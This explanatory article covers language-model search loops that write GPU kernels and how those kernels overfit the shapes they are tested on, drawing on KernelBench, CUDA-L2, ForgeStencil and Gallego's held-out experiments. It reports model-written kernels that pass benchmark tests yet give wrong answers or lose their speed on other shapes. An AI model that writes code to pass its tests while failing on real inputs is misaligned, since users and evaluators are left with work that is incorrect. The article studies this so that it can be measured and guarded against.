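# AI-generated GPU kernels that overfit the input shapes they were tested on

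## GPU kernels and the search loops that write them

A GPU kernel is a program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, in parallel on a graphics processor. Machine learning spends most of its computing time in these programs. Experts take a long time to write fast ones, so researchers have begun using language models in automated search loops. The model proposes a kernel, a test program checks and times it, and the loop keeps it if it beats the best so far. The resulting kernels are not always as fast on other inputs. In *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), GPT-5.5 optimised a kernel for a three-dimensional Fourier transform (fft3d). On the data sizes measured during the search, the final kernel ran 2.95 times as fast as the unoptimised starting kernel. On a larger size, held out of the search and tested once at the end, it ran only 0.23 times as fast as the starting kernel.

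### What a kernel works on, and with what

A sample task in *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) asks for the product of a 256 × 131,072 matrix A and a 131,072 × 256 matrix B. Those dimensions are the *input shape*. The *configuration* is everything that fixes the test case apart from the random numbers themselves: the shape, the number format (here 32-bit floating point), the distribution from which the test draws its values (here a normal one), and in some tasks further parameters, such as the modulus in a cryptographic routine.

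The paper also prints a very simple kernel that a model wrote for this task. The result has 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries, and the kernel starts one *thread*, a single strand of execution, for each of them. Each thread multiplies the entries in one row of A by those in one column of B and adds up the 131,072 products. The kernel reads the three dimensions from the arrays at run time, so it works for any shape.

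The programmer groups threads into *thread blocks*, in this kernel 256 blocks of 16 by 16 threads. The GPU consists of many small processors, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and all threads of a block run on the same one. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes two kinds of very fast memory on each multiprocessor: *registers*, which hold each thread's private variables, and *shared memory*, through which the threads of a block can exchange data. All other data is in global memory, which every multiprocessor can reach but which is much slower.

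Both fast memories are small. A block whose threads together need more registers than the multiprocessor has cannot start at all. Compilers often get round a shortage by moving some of a thread's variables out to slower memory, which programmers call spilling, and a kernel that spills heavily can lose most of its speed without any visible change in its code. (Apple, whose chips supply much of the evidence on this subject, has its own names: a thread block is a "threadgroup" and shared memory is "threadgroup memory".)

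Much of the skill in writing kernels is in using these resources well. The plain kernel above never uses shared memory, so the 16 threads that work on the same row of the result each load the same row of A separately. A better version copies a patch of A and a patch of B into shared memory, where the whole block can reuse them, then moves on to the next pair. The programmer has to choose the patch size, the number of threads per block and the amount of work per thread, and choices that work well for one input shape may work badly for another.

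Two properties of the chip put a ceiling on all of this: how many arithmetic operations it can do in a second, and how many bytes it can move to and from global memory in that time. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* names both among the factors that limit a function's speed. Which one binds depends on how many operations the kernel does for each byte it moves. Put together, they give the *roofline*, which AMD's *Understanding GPU performance* describes as an upper bound on achievable performance:

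highest throughput = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

By Gallego's figures, the Apple M1 Pro, the chip in the fft3d experiment, can do at most 4,500 billion operations a second and move at most 200 billion bytes a second. A kernel therefore needs to do at least 22.5 operations per byte to reach the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Multiplying each element of one array by a constant and adding it to another array, in 32-bit numbers, takes 2 operations for every 12 bytes moved (two numbers in, one out). It cannot exceed about 33 billion operations a second, less than 1% of the chip's peak. Such work is *bandwidth-bound*, and cleverer arithmetic will not speed it up. The matrix multiplication above does up to 64 operations per byte if the kernel fetches each input number only once, which makes it *compute-bound* on this chip.

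Kernels vary widely in how close they get to the roofline, their performance ceiling. On the sizes that Gallego held out, one finished kernel for a heat equation reached 98% of the roofline, while those for a molecular simulation stayed below 1%. The fraction of the roofline is therefore much more useful for comparing two kernels on the same task than for comparing tasks.

### The search loop, step by step

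A second paper, *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), uses the same kind of loop on a further set of cryptography tasks and prints its prompts and feedback messages, so readers can follow one round in detail. Both papers have a single author, and all their runs used one chip and one search for each pairing of task and model. They are good evidence of how such a loop works but weaker evidence of how often it goes wrong.

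A search begins with a *seed kernel*, which is correct but unoptimised. The model receives a description of the task, the function signatures that the kernel must keep, and the rule the loop uses to score kernels. It must answer with a short explanation of the optimisation and why it should help, followed by one complete kernel. The model's weights stay frozen, so anything it learns about the task during the search comes from the text in its prompt.

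The test program, or *harness*, then compiles the candidate. If compilation fails, the compiler's error message goes back to the model and the candidate scores nothing. Otherwise, the harness runs the kernel on each *measured configuration*, meaning those the search uses to check and time candidates. Each of Gallego's tasks has three measured configurations.

The harness checks a kernel by comparing its output with that of a trusted reference program. Floating-point comparisons need a tolerance because computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In the Fourier task, an output may differ from the reference by up to 0.001 plus 0.001 times the largest value in the reference output. The cryptographic tasks use integers, so their outputs must match the reference bit for bit.

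Timing comes next. The harness runs the kernel three times without counting, to warm up the hardware, then ten times with the clock on, and takes the median. From the time it works out the throughput, and from that the fraction of the roofline. The score of a kernel κ over the set Σ of measured configurations is

$$S(\kappa)=\Big(\prod_{\sigma\in\Sigma} f(\kappa,\sigma)\Big)^{1/|\Sigma|}\;\prod_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\chi(\kappa,\sigma)$$

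where f is the fraction of the roofline that the kernel reaches on configuration σ, and χ is 1 if its output there is correct and 0 if not. The first factor is a geometric mean. In the example message that Gallego prints, a hashing kernel reaches 21.4%, 25.8% and 26.8% of the ceiling on its three configurations, which gives a score of 0.2456. One wrong answer on any of the three would have brought it to zero.

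A candidate replaces the best kernel so far only if it scores strictly higher; otherwise the loop discards it. Researchers on evolutionary algorithms call this a (1+1) strategy, the simplest kind, because each round has one parent and one child. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to search for many kinds of programs, also use measured scores to improve programs.

Finally, the harness writes the feedback for the next round. For each measured configuration, it reports whether the result was correct and, if so, the running time, the throughput and the fraction of the roofline. The feedback also includes the model's last attempt, the best kernel so far and a short history of scores. When three correct attempts in a row score within 15% of the best without beating it, the harness adds an instruction to stop making small edits and try a structurally different design. In *Metal-Sci*,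 most tasks ran for ten rounds, and one ran for 25.

Only results from the measured configurations guide the search. Gallego also set aside one *held-out configuration* for each task and ran only the search's final kernel on it, after the last round. The figure of 0.23 for fft3d comes from that run. Without it, the search would have ended with a correct kernel, a speedup of 2.95 and no sign of a problem.

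### KernelBench and the test at one shape

Most later work on model-written kernels starts from the protocol of KernelBench, which Ouyang, Guo and colleagues released in February 2025. It has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The first level has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution. The second level has 100 tasks that chain several operations together, so a model can gain speed by fusing them into one kernel that reads and writes global memory less often. The last 50 tasks are whole network architectures. For each task, the model receives the PyTorch code and writes a replacement, choosing which operations to rewrite and which to leave to PyTorch.

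Each task comes with a function that generates inputs of a fixed shape with random values. The harness runs the original and the replacement on five such inputs and accepts the replacement if the two outputs match each time, within a wide tolerance. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a post by the group behind the benchmark, gives the tolerance as 0.01, both absolute and relative, to allow for lower precision and different algorithms. To measure speed, the harness does three warm-up runs and 100 timed runs, all at the same shape, and averages the timed runs.

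Speedup here is PyTorch's time divided by the new kernel's time. PyTorch is a much harder baseline than a seed kernel because it calls libraries that experts have tuned for years. The two kinds of speedup are not directly comparable, since a kernel 2.95 times as fast as its seed could still be slower than a library.

To score a model over the whole set, Ouyang and colleagues defined a measure called fast_p. It is the share of the N tasks on which the model's kernel is correct and also more than p times as fast as the baseline:

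$$\text{fast}_p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i>p\big)$$

Suppose a model attempts four tasks, gets one wrong, and solves the others with speedups of 0.8, 1.3 and 2.5. Its fast_0 is 75%, which is its rate of correct answers. Its fast_1 is 50% and its fast_2 is 25%.

KernelBench is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it reports results both for a single attempt per task and for attempts inside a loop. When DeepSeek-R1 was given its previous kernel along with error messages and timing data, and the best kernel from ten turns was counted, its fast_1 on the second level rose from 36% to 72%. The models of early 2025 and their scores are now outdated, but the gain from feedback helps explain why loops became popular.

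KernelBench's protocol is still in use, although several groups have found weaknesses in its correctness tests, as *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) notes. *InCoder-32B*, a model paper from March 2026, still reports fast_1 for each level. Other benchmarks also test kernels on a single shape. Gallego compares six earlier kernel benchmarks and credits only KernelCraft with varying the configuration in its scoring.

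The single shape was a deliberate choice. A kernel tuned to one shape can be much faster than a general one, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab wrote that it checked correctness only on the given shapes because the project aimed for cheap, specialised kernels. Problems arise when someone treats the result as evidence about the operation in general, or uses the kernel where it will receive other shapes.

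Correctness is one of two things that can then fail. Suppose a candidate kernel for the sample multiplication hard-codes the length of its inner loop as 131,072, while the plain kernel reads the length from the arrays. At the test shape, both kernels compute the same sums, and the candidate may well be faster because its loop length is fixed at compile time. On matrices with an inner dimension of 100,000, it would read past the end of its rows. With an inner dimension of 200,000, it would leave out about a third of the products and return a matrix of the right size with wrong values.

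A kernel can also overfit in speed. On a task with very long sums and a small result, a candidate might run faster by splitting each sum into pieces and spreading them over extra thread blocks. A large result made of short sums already has enough blocks, so splitting gains nothing, and adding the pieces together still takes time. The kernel's answers would all be correct, but it could be slower than one that doesn't split the sums.

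Testing at one shape cannot detect either failure, even with more random inputs. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether five inputs were enough by also running 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs. Fifty kernels passed on every input in both tests, and none passed on some inputs and failed on others. This is decent support for stopping at five inputs when the shape is fixed, but the hard-coded loop and the split sums would also have passed on all 100 inputs.

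## Why fast kernels are fitted to a shape, and when that is legitimate

Fixed loop lengths and split sums are standard techniques that human experts use as readily as language models do, because few design choices suit every shape. *Why are CUDA kernels hard to optimize?*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes a study of low-precision matrix multiplication on eight GPU models from three vendors. The researchers found about half a dozen causes of uneven speed and concluded that it is difficult to get consistently high performance across all the sizes a user might want.

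### Choices that depend on the dimensions

Multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives a result with M rows and N columns, where each entry is the sum of K products. The GPU divides this result into rectangular *tiles* and gives each tile to one thread block. The block works along the K dimension, one strip of A and B at a time, and keeps a running sum for each entry (NVIDIA, *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, 2023).

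Large tiles reduce memory traffic. For each position along K, a 128 × 128 tile needs 128 numbers from A and 128 from B for 16,384 multiply-adds, or 64 per number loaded. A 32 × 32 tile needs 64 numbers for 1,024 multiply-adds, or 16 per number loaded. A kernel using the smaller tile therefore loads four times as much data to do the same work.

But using larger tiles means there are fewer of them, and a GPU needs at least one tile per multiprocessor to keep them all busy. NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU, has 108 multiprocessors. The table applies both tile sizes to a large result and a small one, assuming for simplicity that each multiprocessor works on one tile at a time.

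| Result | Tile | Number of tiles | Multiprocessors with work at the start | Multiply-adds per number loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4096 × 4096 | 128 × 128 | 1,024 | 108 of 108 | 64 |
| 4096 × 4096 | 32 × 32 | 16,384 | 108 of 108 | 16 |
| 256 × 256 | 128 × 128 | 4 | 4 of 108 (4%) | 64 |
| 256 × 256 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 64 of 108 (59%) | 16 |

On the large result, both tile sizes keep the whole chip busy, so the 128 × 128 tile should be faster because it moves less data. On the small result, the 128 × 128 tile leaves 104 multiprocessors idle, so the 32 × 32 tile will probably be faster even though it moves more data.

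A kernel's run time can also jump between two nearly identical shapes. In one of NVIDIA's examples, M is 2,304, K is 4,096 and the tiles are 256 × 128. With N = 1,536, the result has 9 × 12 = 108 tiles, exactly one for each multiprocessor. With N = 1,544, about half a percent larger, it has 117. The last nine tiles run in a second round, which programmers call a *wave*. The run time roughly doubles, even though 99 multiprocessors are idle during that second wave.

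The tile size in turn constrains the number of threads per block. A 128 × 128 tile has 16,384 running sums. With 256 threads, each thread holds 64 sums in its registers. With 64 threads, each would have to hold 256, but an NVIDIA GPU allows a thread at most 255 registers, so the compiler would have to spill some values to memory. A 32 × 32 tile has only 1,024 sums, which 64 threads can hold easily.

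Shared memory also limits how many strips a kernel can load ahead. Fast kernels load several ahead so that the arithmetic never waits for data, and each strip needs a buffer. With 16-bit numbers and strips 64 deep, a 128 × 128 tile needs 32 KB for each pair of strips. Four pairs take 128 KB of the A100's 164 KB, and six do not fit unless the programmer makes the strips shallower or the tile smaller. Whether six would help depends on K. If K is 128, the block takes only two steps, so it could never fill more than two pairs of buffers. *CUDA-L2* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write a separate matrix-multiplication kernel for each of 1,000 shapes. Those kernels buffered more when K was larger, with two or three stages for K up to 128 and six or more for K above about 8,000.

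Fast kernels also rely on alignment. A thread can fetch four 32-bit numbers with one instruction, called a *vectorised load*, if the first number's address is divisible by 16 bytes. Every row of a matrix starts at such an address when rows hold 4,096 numbers, but with 4,097 the second row starts 4 bytes too late, and a kernel that assumes alignment will fail there. Tensor Cores, the units on NVIDIA's chips that multiply small matrices directly, also work best with aligned data. Before version 11.0, cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines, could not use them for unaligned dimensions. Lifting that restriction made multiplications with an unaligned K run two to four times as fast, though aligned ones were still faster.

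A fixed loop length also helps because it lets the compiler *unroll* the loop. A loop that always runs 64 times, for example, can be written out as 64 iterations, one after another. Unrolling removes the counter and the end-of-loop test, lets the processor overlap neighbouring iterations, and lets the compiler determine exactly how many registers the code needs.

Splitting the sums would suit KernelBench's sample task, whose 256 × 256 result fills only four tiles of 128 × 128. Cutting each long sum into 27 pieces gives 108 blocks, one for every multiprocessor on an A100. NVIDIA's own libraries can also split sums this way. A 4096 × 4096 result would gain nothing from splitting because it already has 1,024 tiles.

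Fast kernels for operations other than matrix multiplication are also fitted to a shape. *ForgeStencil* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent to write kernels for *stencils*, which update every point of a grid from its neighbours and account for much of the computation in weather and fluid simulations. For one seven-point stencil in 16-bit numbers, the system ended up with different kernels for cubes and for long thin slabs, although the arithmetic at each grid point was identical.

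### The dispute over testing other shapes

If speed comes from fitting the code to a shape, testing the code on a different shape may seem unfair. *KernelBench-Verified* takes this view and leaves every shape unchanged. It does change the values of the test inputs, to catch shortcuts such as a kernel that skips the work because every input happens to be positive.

Its main example is a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for Problem 92 of KernelBench's second level. The task is a convolution with 64 output channels, followed by a normalisation, two activation functions, an addition, and a final step that combines the 64 channels at each position into one number. GPT-5.5 fused everything after the normalisation statistics into a single pass, in which one thread handles all 64 channels of a position in a fixed-length loop. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

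*KernelBench-Verified* attributes the gain to the constant 64, which lets the compiler unroll the loop completely and keep all the intermediate values in registers, so the kernel never writes them to global memory between steps. If the loop length were known only at run time, the compiler could not unroll the loop fully and might spill values from registers to memory, which would undo much of the benefit of fusing. The paper concludes that shape specialisation is how CUDA kernels get their speed, and the main reason that hand-written kernels beat generic libraries. On this view, testing a kernel at other shapes would measure its robustness to shape changes but reveal little about how well the model had optimised it.

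The mechanism is sound, but the paper supports it only by reasoning about how compilers behave. It does not time a version of the kernel with a variable loop length, so it is unclear how much of the 2.2 comes from the constant and how much from the fusion.

Chen and colleagues call the speed that a program loses by serving many cases the "generality tax". They argue that people accepted it only because writing a separate kernel for each case took too much work, and that there is less reason to accept it now that agents can write kernels with little effort. Their system makes one kernel for each combination of stencil, grid shape and number format, and it beat the fastest public alternative in all 37 cases they compared on an A100. In the 13 comparisons where both sides used 32-bit numbers, the geometric mean speedup was 2.35. These results do not measure the tax, because the baselines are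 other people's systems and the speedup includes everything the agent did better, whether or not it depended on the shape. Isolating the tax would require comparing the specialised kernels with the best general kernel that the same agent could write.

By contrast, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that testing a task on one input configuration makes it unsuitable for finding general-purpose kernels. They write that kernels in production meet varied shapes and number formats, which many model-written kernels that do well on a benchmark cannot handle. Their benchmark, robust-kbench, therefore gives its tasks several input configurations. They also tried putting the input shape into the model's prompt and found that this could make the resulting kernels faster. The two papers therefore agree that knowing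 the shape helps, but disagree about what a benchmark should reward.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all dimensions alike. In a deployed neural network, some dimensions are set by the architecture. A layer with 64 channels keeps that number on every call until someone changes the model, so relying on it limits a kernel very little. Other dimensions change with the traffic, such as the number of requests in a batch or the length of a text. Problem 92 supports the argument in *KernelBench-Verified* because GPT-5.5 fixed a dimension that the architecture sets. The argument would be much weaker for a kernel that worked only with a batch of 128.

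In the paper's audit, whether a kernel counted as a hack depended on the standard applied. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, inspected 453 kernels that had passed all the tests and run faster than PyTorch. Their instructions told them to consider whether each kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, not just the shapes in the test. Both models flagged the Problem 92 kernel as a hack, since it ignores any channel after the 64th. Both also flagged a kernel for a vision transformer, an image-recognition network, that fixes the width of the network's internal vectors at 128. The authors overruled them and classed both kernels as legitimate shape specialisation. The models had correctly answered the question in their instructions, but the authors were applying a different standard.

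### What someone claims the kernel can do

The two standards apply to different claims about the same code. Someone who says "This code computes Problem 92 with 64 channels, 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch" is making a claim about only that shape, so a test with 128 channels is irrelevant. But if they say "This code can replace these PyTorch operations", they are claiming that it works for every shape PyTorch accepts, and one failed run with 128 channels would refute that.

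A specialised kernel is legitimate if three conditions hold. Its author declares the domain, the inputs for which the fast code should work. A *guard*, a check that runs before the fast code, stops or reroutes every input outside that domain. If the kernel is also meant to serve those other inputs, an adequate fallback path handles them.

Declaring a kernel's shape requirements gives limited protection on its own. The README of *tritllm-kernel*, a small project with kernels for compressed language models, lists the code's assumptions and what happens when a caller breaks them. For example, the number of input features must be divisible by 64. If it is not, the kernel silently drops the last incomplete group and returns a wrong answer for that row. The README advises users to pad the matrix with zeros to the next multiple of 64. This honest documentation helps people who read it, but it does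 not protect a program that calls the kernel automatically with an unsupported size.

The Problem 92 kernel has neither a declaration nor an adequate guard, and the missing guard is hard to defend on grounds of speed. The code receives the real number of channels at run time and stops the loop early if there are fewer than 64. If there are more, it carries on as though there were 64 and returns an array of the right size with wrong values. One comparison before the launch would prevent this. It would run once per call, outside the loop, so the compiler could still unroll all 64 iterations, and it would take negligible time compared with the kernel. *KernelBench-Verified* is right that the fixed length is a real optimisation, but the kernel could keep it without returning wrong values for 128 channels.

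The vision transformer kernel is a more worrying case, because the reference code's default vector width is 512 and the benchmark uses 128. In the same network with default settings, GPT-5.5's kernel would leave three quarters of the terms out of its dot products. The kernel was 1.7 times as fast as PyTorch at width 128. A guard that checked the width could have kept that speed and sent the default width to PyTorch.

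In a blog post about an entry for a kernel leaderboard, Brian (2026) describes a program that uses custom matrix-multiplication code for a few chosen shapes and falls back to PyTorch for everything else. During development, the custom code gave wrong results on the shape (2048, 2048, 2048), and Brian took that shape off the custom path. The code used tiles of 128 × 128 and moved along K in steps of 64. Since 2,048 is a multiple of both, incomplete tiles at the edges, the usual cause of such errors, cannot explain the mismatch. The boundary of a domain therefore needs testing too, because an author who relied on the design alone could easily have declared the domain to be "all multiples of 128" and been wrong.

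A fallback path can also be correct but too slow to be useful. Suppose a program spends 80% of its matrix-multiplication time on one shape and 20% on others, and a specialised kernel runs the common shape twice as fast as the library. If the fallback is the library itself, the total time drops to 0.8 / 2 + 0.2 = 0.6 of what it was. If the fallback is unoptimised code that runs at a quarter of the library's speed, the total is 0.8 / 2 + 0.2 / 0.25 = 1.2, so the program becomes slower even though timing only the common shape would show a twofold speedup.

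This also weakens the objection to testing other shapes. A test can run a 64-channel kernel with 128 channels and accept either a correct answer or a clear error. It would be unfair to require the same speed with 128 channels unless someone had claimed it. A kernel that checks its input shape and rejects unsupported ones passes this test without losing measured speed, but the Problem 92 kernel fails.

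### How libraries and compilers choose by shape

Widely used software has worked this way for years. cuBLAS contains many kernels, though it looks like one routine to the programmer. NVIDIA lists tile sizes from 256 × 128, the most efficient, down to 64 × 64, the least. When PyTorch calls cuBLAS, a heuristic inside the library uses the dimensions to pick the option it predicts will be fastest. AMD's *Using logging and heuristics* describes the same arrangement in the company's hipBLASLt library, which chooses by problem size and GPU configuration. Each kernel in such a library may be narrow, but the library as a whole is general because its selection code covers every input and some kernel can handle each one.

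NVIDIA reports that the cuBLAS heuristic reached 93% of the best available performance on average over a large set of problems, and warns that it will not always return the fastest kernel in the library. A kernel fitted to one shape can therefore beat the library just by using a better tile size than the heuristic would have chosen. Some speedups over a library will come from this.

The alternative to predicting which option is fastest is to measure them, which programmers call *autotuning*. According to NVIDIA's guide, some frameworks have a benchmark mode that times all the options before training starts and keeps the fastest. Autotuning is more reliable than a heuristic but can be slow. An exhaustive search for matrix multiplication may compile and time thousands of variants, which NVIDIA says can take many hours.

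Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels in Python, can retune a kernel when the shape of its input changes. The programmer writes one kernel with adjustable settings, such as the tile size, and lists the settings to try. The `key` argument names the inputs that matter for the choice. Whenever one of those inputs takes a new value, Triton times all the listed settings again. The guide to Triton-Ascend, a version for Huawei's AI chips, says that `key` is in effect the lookup key for a cache of tuning results. It says most keys include shape parameters, such as M, N and K or the length of a text, because these often have a large effect on the best tile size.

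The key lists the dimensions the tuning depends on, and a programmer can leave one out. If a kernel takes texts of varying length but the key omits length, Triton times the settings on the first text the kernel receives and reuses the fastest ones for all the others. If that text was short, the settings may suit only short texts. This is the same problem as in the tile example, except that it comes from a programmer's omission rather than a search loop's narrow test. The omission affects only speed, as long as the kernel itself handles any length correctly.

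PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, applies the same principle to correctness. When it compiles a function, it may assume that the inputs will always have their current shape, which lets it generate faster code. It stores each assumption as a guard and checks the guards on every later call. If a guard fails, it recompiles the function instead of running the specialised code, so a new shape causes a delay but the result is still correct. By default, when it recompiles, it tries to treat the dimension that changed as variable.

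ForgeStencil has a looser version of this arrangement, in which the fallback is to write another kernel. If its collection has a kernel for the stencil but only at another grid shape or in another number format, the agent writes a new one, starting from what it learned about the bottleneck in the neighbouring case. However, it does not need a separate kernel for every case. The 41 configurations that Chen and colleagues benchmarked used only 15 of the collection's 81 kernels. For one family of stencils, measurements showed that a single kernel could serve both the 4-step and the 8-step variant.

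### A thousand kernels for a thousand shapes

CUDA-L2 takes specialisation about as far as anyone has for matrix multiplication. Su and colleagues chose ten values for each of M, N and K, from 64 to 16,384, and covered all 1,000 combinations with 16-bit kernels for the A100. Unlike Gallego's loop, their method changes the model's weights, using reinforcement learning that rewards fast kernels and penalises numerical error and long code.

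The finished kernels varied with the shape. The tile's height grew from about 60 rows for small M to about 160 for M above 4,000. Kernels for small matrices were short and had simple memory access, while those for large matrices were elaborate and loaded data many steps ahead. The proportion of kernels that reordered thread blocks so that neighbours could share cached data rose from 44% for the smallest problems to 99% for the largest.

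A kernel's speed on a given shape can depend heavily on its tile height. For M = 8,192, N = 512 and K = 2,048, the model used tiles 160 rows high. Since 160 does not divide 8,192, it padded the matrix with zeros to 8,320 rows, which adds about 1.6% more work. This kernel was still 15.2% faster than the best result Su and colleagues got from NVIDIA's library with the same matrix layout. With 128 rows, a more conventional height, the advantage shrank to 0.4%, and with 256 rows the kernel was 15.7% slower than the library.

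Waves may explain the unusual choice of 160 rows. If the tiles are 128 columns wide and each multiprocessor takes one at a time, 160 rows gives 52 × 4 = 208 tiles, which just fit into two waves of 108. With 128 rows there are 256 tiles, which need a third wave. With 256 rows there are only 128 tiles, but these much larger tiles still need two waves, and the second is mostly empty. This is a reconstruction. Su and colleagues say only that the model balanced the overhead of padding against the benefit of a better tile. If the reconstruction is right, the advantage of 160 rows depends on M, N and the A100's 108 multiprocessors, and a change in any of them could remove it.

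Averaged over the 1,000 shapes, with kernels running back to back, the CUDA-L2 kernels were 19.2% faster than cuBLAS with its default selection. For a stronger baseline, Su and colleagues timed up to 100 of the library's own candidates for each shape and kept the fastest. CUDA-L2 was 11.4% faster than this baseline on average, and it was faster on 793 of the 1,000 shapes. So anyone willing to tune for each shape could have gotten a good part of the gain over default cuBLAS from NVIDIA's existing kernels, and the rest came from new code. The 11.4% gain is still a strong result, because the baseline was also tuned shape by shape.

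All these figures are for shapes on the list, and Su and colleagues report none for shapes between the listed values. According to SourcePulse's *CUDA-L2*, a third-party summary of the project's code repository, users with other shapes can pad their matrices with zeros to fit a listed shape or ask the developers for a new kernel. According to the same summary, the developers do not guarantee the kernels' performance on GPUs other than the A100.

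Padding gives correct results because the added zeros contribute nothing to the sums, but its speed depends on the distance to the next listed value. A dimension of 8,100 needs about 1% padding to reach 8,192, while one of 8,200 needs 50% to reach 12,288. If one of the three dimensions is 8,200, the kernel does 1.5 times the necessary arithmetic, and if all three are, it does about 3.4 times. An average advantage of 19% over cuBLAS cannot make up for that. Most neighbouring values on the list are a factor of two apart, so a large share of the shapes between them would run faster in cuBLAS. The sensible way to use CUDA-L2 is to treat its 1,000 shapes as the declared domain, pad only shapes slightly smaller than these, and leave the rest to cuBLAS.

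## How selection by measured speed favours narrow code

A declared domain, a guard and an adequate fallback path make a specialised kernel safe to use, but they do not make it faster on the configurations a search measures. Gallego's loop evaluates kernels only on those configurations, so a kernel's behaviour on other inputs does not affect whether the loop keeps it.

Suppose the best kernel so far has a fast path for the measured configurations and a fallback path for everything else. A new candidate makes the fallback twice as fast and changes nothing else. It scores the same, so the loop discards it unless timing noise pushes its score up. The next candidate is 3% faster on the measured configurations but makes the fallback five times slower. The loop keeps this one and builds on it in the next round, and nothing in the feedback shows that the fallback got slower.

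Most searches last ten to 15 rounds, so time spent on the fallback also takes away from work that could raise the score. Selection by measured speed would favour narrow code without any intention to cheat, even if the edits were random, as long as some of them made the kernel faster on the measured configurations and slower on others.

How much speed a kernel loses on untested input shapes depends on how the model edits the seed kernel's general code, which handles every input. If the model adds a fast path in front of that code and leaves the rest unchanged, other inputs should run about as fast as before. They run slower if the model rewrites the general code badly or changes something that both paths share.

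### Three models on 22 tasks

Gallego tests how often this happens in two papers. *Metal-Sci* has ten tasks from scientific computing, such as fluid flow, molecular motion and Fourier transforms. *Gaming Without an Attacker* adds Metal-ZK, which has 12 cryptography tasks, many of them components of zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The kernels are written in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on the tasks separately, and 65 of the 66 possible searches finished.

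In *Metal-Sci*, the held-out configuration differs from the three measured ones only in size, and for nine of the ten tasks it lies between measured sizes. The heat-equation search, for example, measured square grids with sides of 256, 512 and 1,024, and the held-out grid had a side of 768. Only the Fourier transform had a held-out size beyond the measured range. The held-out configurations in *Metal-ZK* mostly differ more from the measured ones. Ten of its tasks change a mathematical parameter, such as the modulus or the number of inputs to a hash, one changes only the size, and one changes the distribution of the data.

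The harness passes these parameters to the kernel at run time, and the Metal-ZK task descriptions require the kernel to read the passed values instead of hard-coding them. A kernel can meet this requirement and still specialise by reading a parameter and then branching on its value.

The search maximises S, the geometric-mean score on the measured configurations. The held-out score Φ is the same quantity for the single held-out configuration σ*:

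$$\Phi(\kappa)=f(\kappa,\sigma^*)\,\chi(\kappa,\sigma^*)$$

Gallego then compares the final kernel κ* with the seed kernel κ₀ on both scores:

$$\text{measured speedup}=\frac{S(\kappa^*)}{S(\kappa_0)},\qquad \text{held-out speedup}=\frac{\Phi(\kappa^*)}{\Phi(\kappa_0)}$$

The seed and the final kernel have the same roofline ceiling on each configuration, so the ceilings cancel in these ratios. For a correct kernel, the measured speedup is therefore the geometric mean of its three speedups over the seed.

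A search counts as a win if its measured speedup is at least 1.05. The win transfers if the final kernel is also correct on the held-out configuration and at least 1.05 times as fast as the seed there.

| Suite | Finished searches | Wins | Transferred | Did not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal-Sci | 30 | 21 | 14 | 7 (33%) |
| Metal-ZK | 35 | 32 | 23 | 9 (28%) |
| Both | 65 | 53 | 37 | 16 (30%) |

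Sixteen of the 53 wins (30%) did not transfer. If the wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%, but the real uncertainty is larger because many of the wins share a task. Six of 19 wins failed to transfer for Opus 4.7, four of 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and six of 17 for GPT-5.5. These numbers are too small to rank the models.

### What the 30% contains

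Two of the 16 kernels that did not transfer gave wrong results on the held-out configuration, and two others fell to about a quarter and a third of the seed's speed. The remaining 12 ran at 0.88 to 1.02 times the seed's speed. So in most cases the gain disappeared, as one would expect if a model tuned one path and left the general code mostly unchanged. But other causes can produce the same result. Gallego attributes two of the 12 to hardware limits, because the seed was already close to the maximum possible speed on the held-out configuration.

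Small wins failed to transfer much more often than large ones. Nine of the 16 wins with a measured speedup below 1.5 did not transfer, compared with seven of the 37 larger wins. (These group sizes match the headline figures by coincidence.) This is partly because a speedup of 1.1 has to shrink only slightly to miss the threshold of 1.05.

Timing noise also makes small changes in measured speed hard to interpret. When Gallego timed four Metal-ZK seed kernels eight times each, the score varied by less than 1% for three kernels but by about 10% for the fourth. Gallego reports that, for the scientific tasks, the roofline fraction at a single held-out size could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, depending on the chip's temperature and what was in its cache. Timing the seed and the final kernel in the same session removes some of this variation.

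Some measurement noise may remain. On the heat equation, the final kernels from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were no faster than the seed on the measured sizes, yet they ran at 0.86 and 0.82 times its speed on the held-out size. Either the noise is large or these kernels became slower on the held-out size without getting faster on the measured ones. A held-out speedup of 0.94 in this suite is therefore good evidence that the kernel was no faster than the seed on the held-out size, but weak evidence that it was slower.

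The 37 transfers also vary. In 17 of them, the held-out speedup was at least as large as the measured one. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel for a statistical sampling method was 10.7 times as fast as the seed on the measured configurations and 17.6 times as fast on the held-out one. At the other extreme, Opus 4.7's kernel for a cryptographic lookup check fell from 44 times the seed's speed to 4.8 times. It still counts as a transfer because 4.8 is well above 1.05, but most of the measured gain was specific to the measured configurations. In another four of the 37, the task description revealed the held-out configuration and the model wrote code for it, so those four are weak evidence of generality.

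### Where the two scores part

For three searches, Gallego later ran each successive best kernel on the held-out configuration and compared its held-out score with its measured score, both relative to the seed. The two scores behave similarly until the model makes an edit that ties the kernel to the measured configurations. The measured score then keeps rising, while the held-out score falls below the seed's or drops to zero because the output is wrong.

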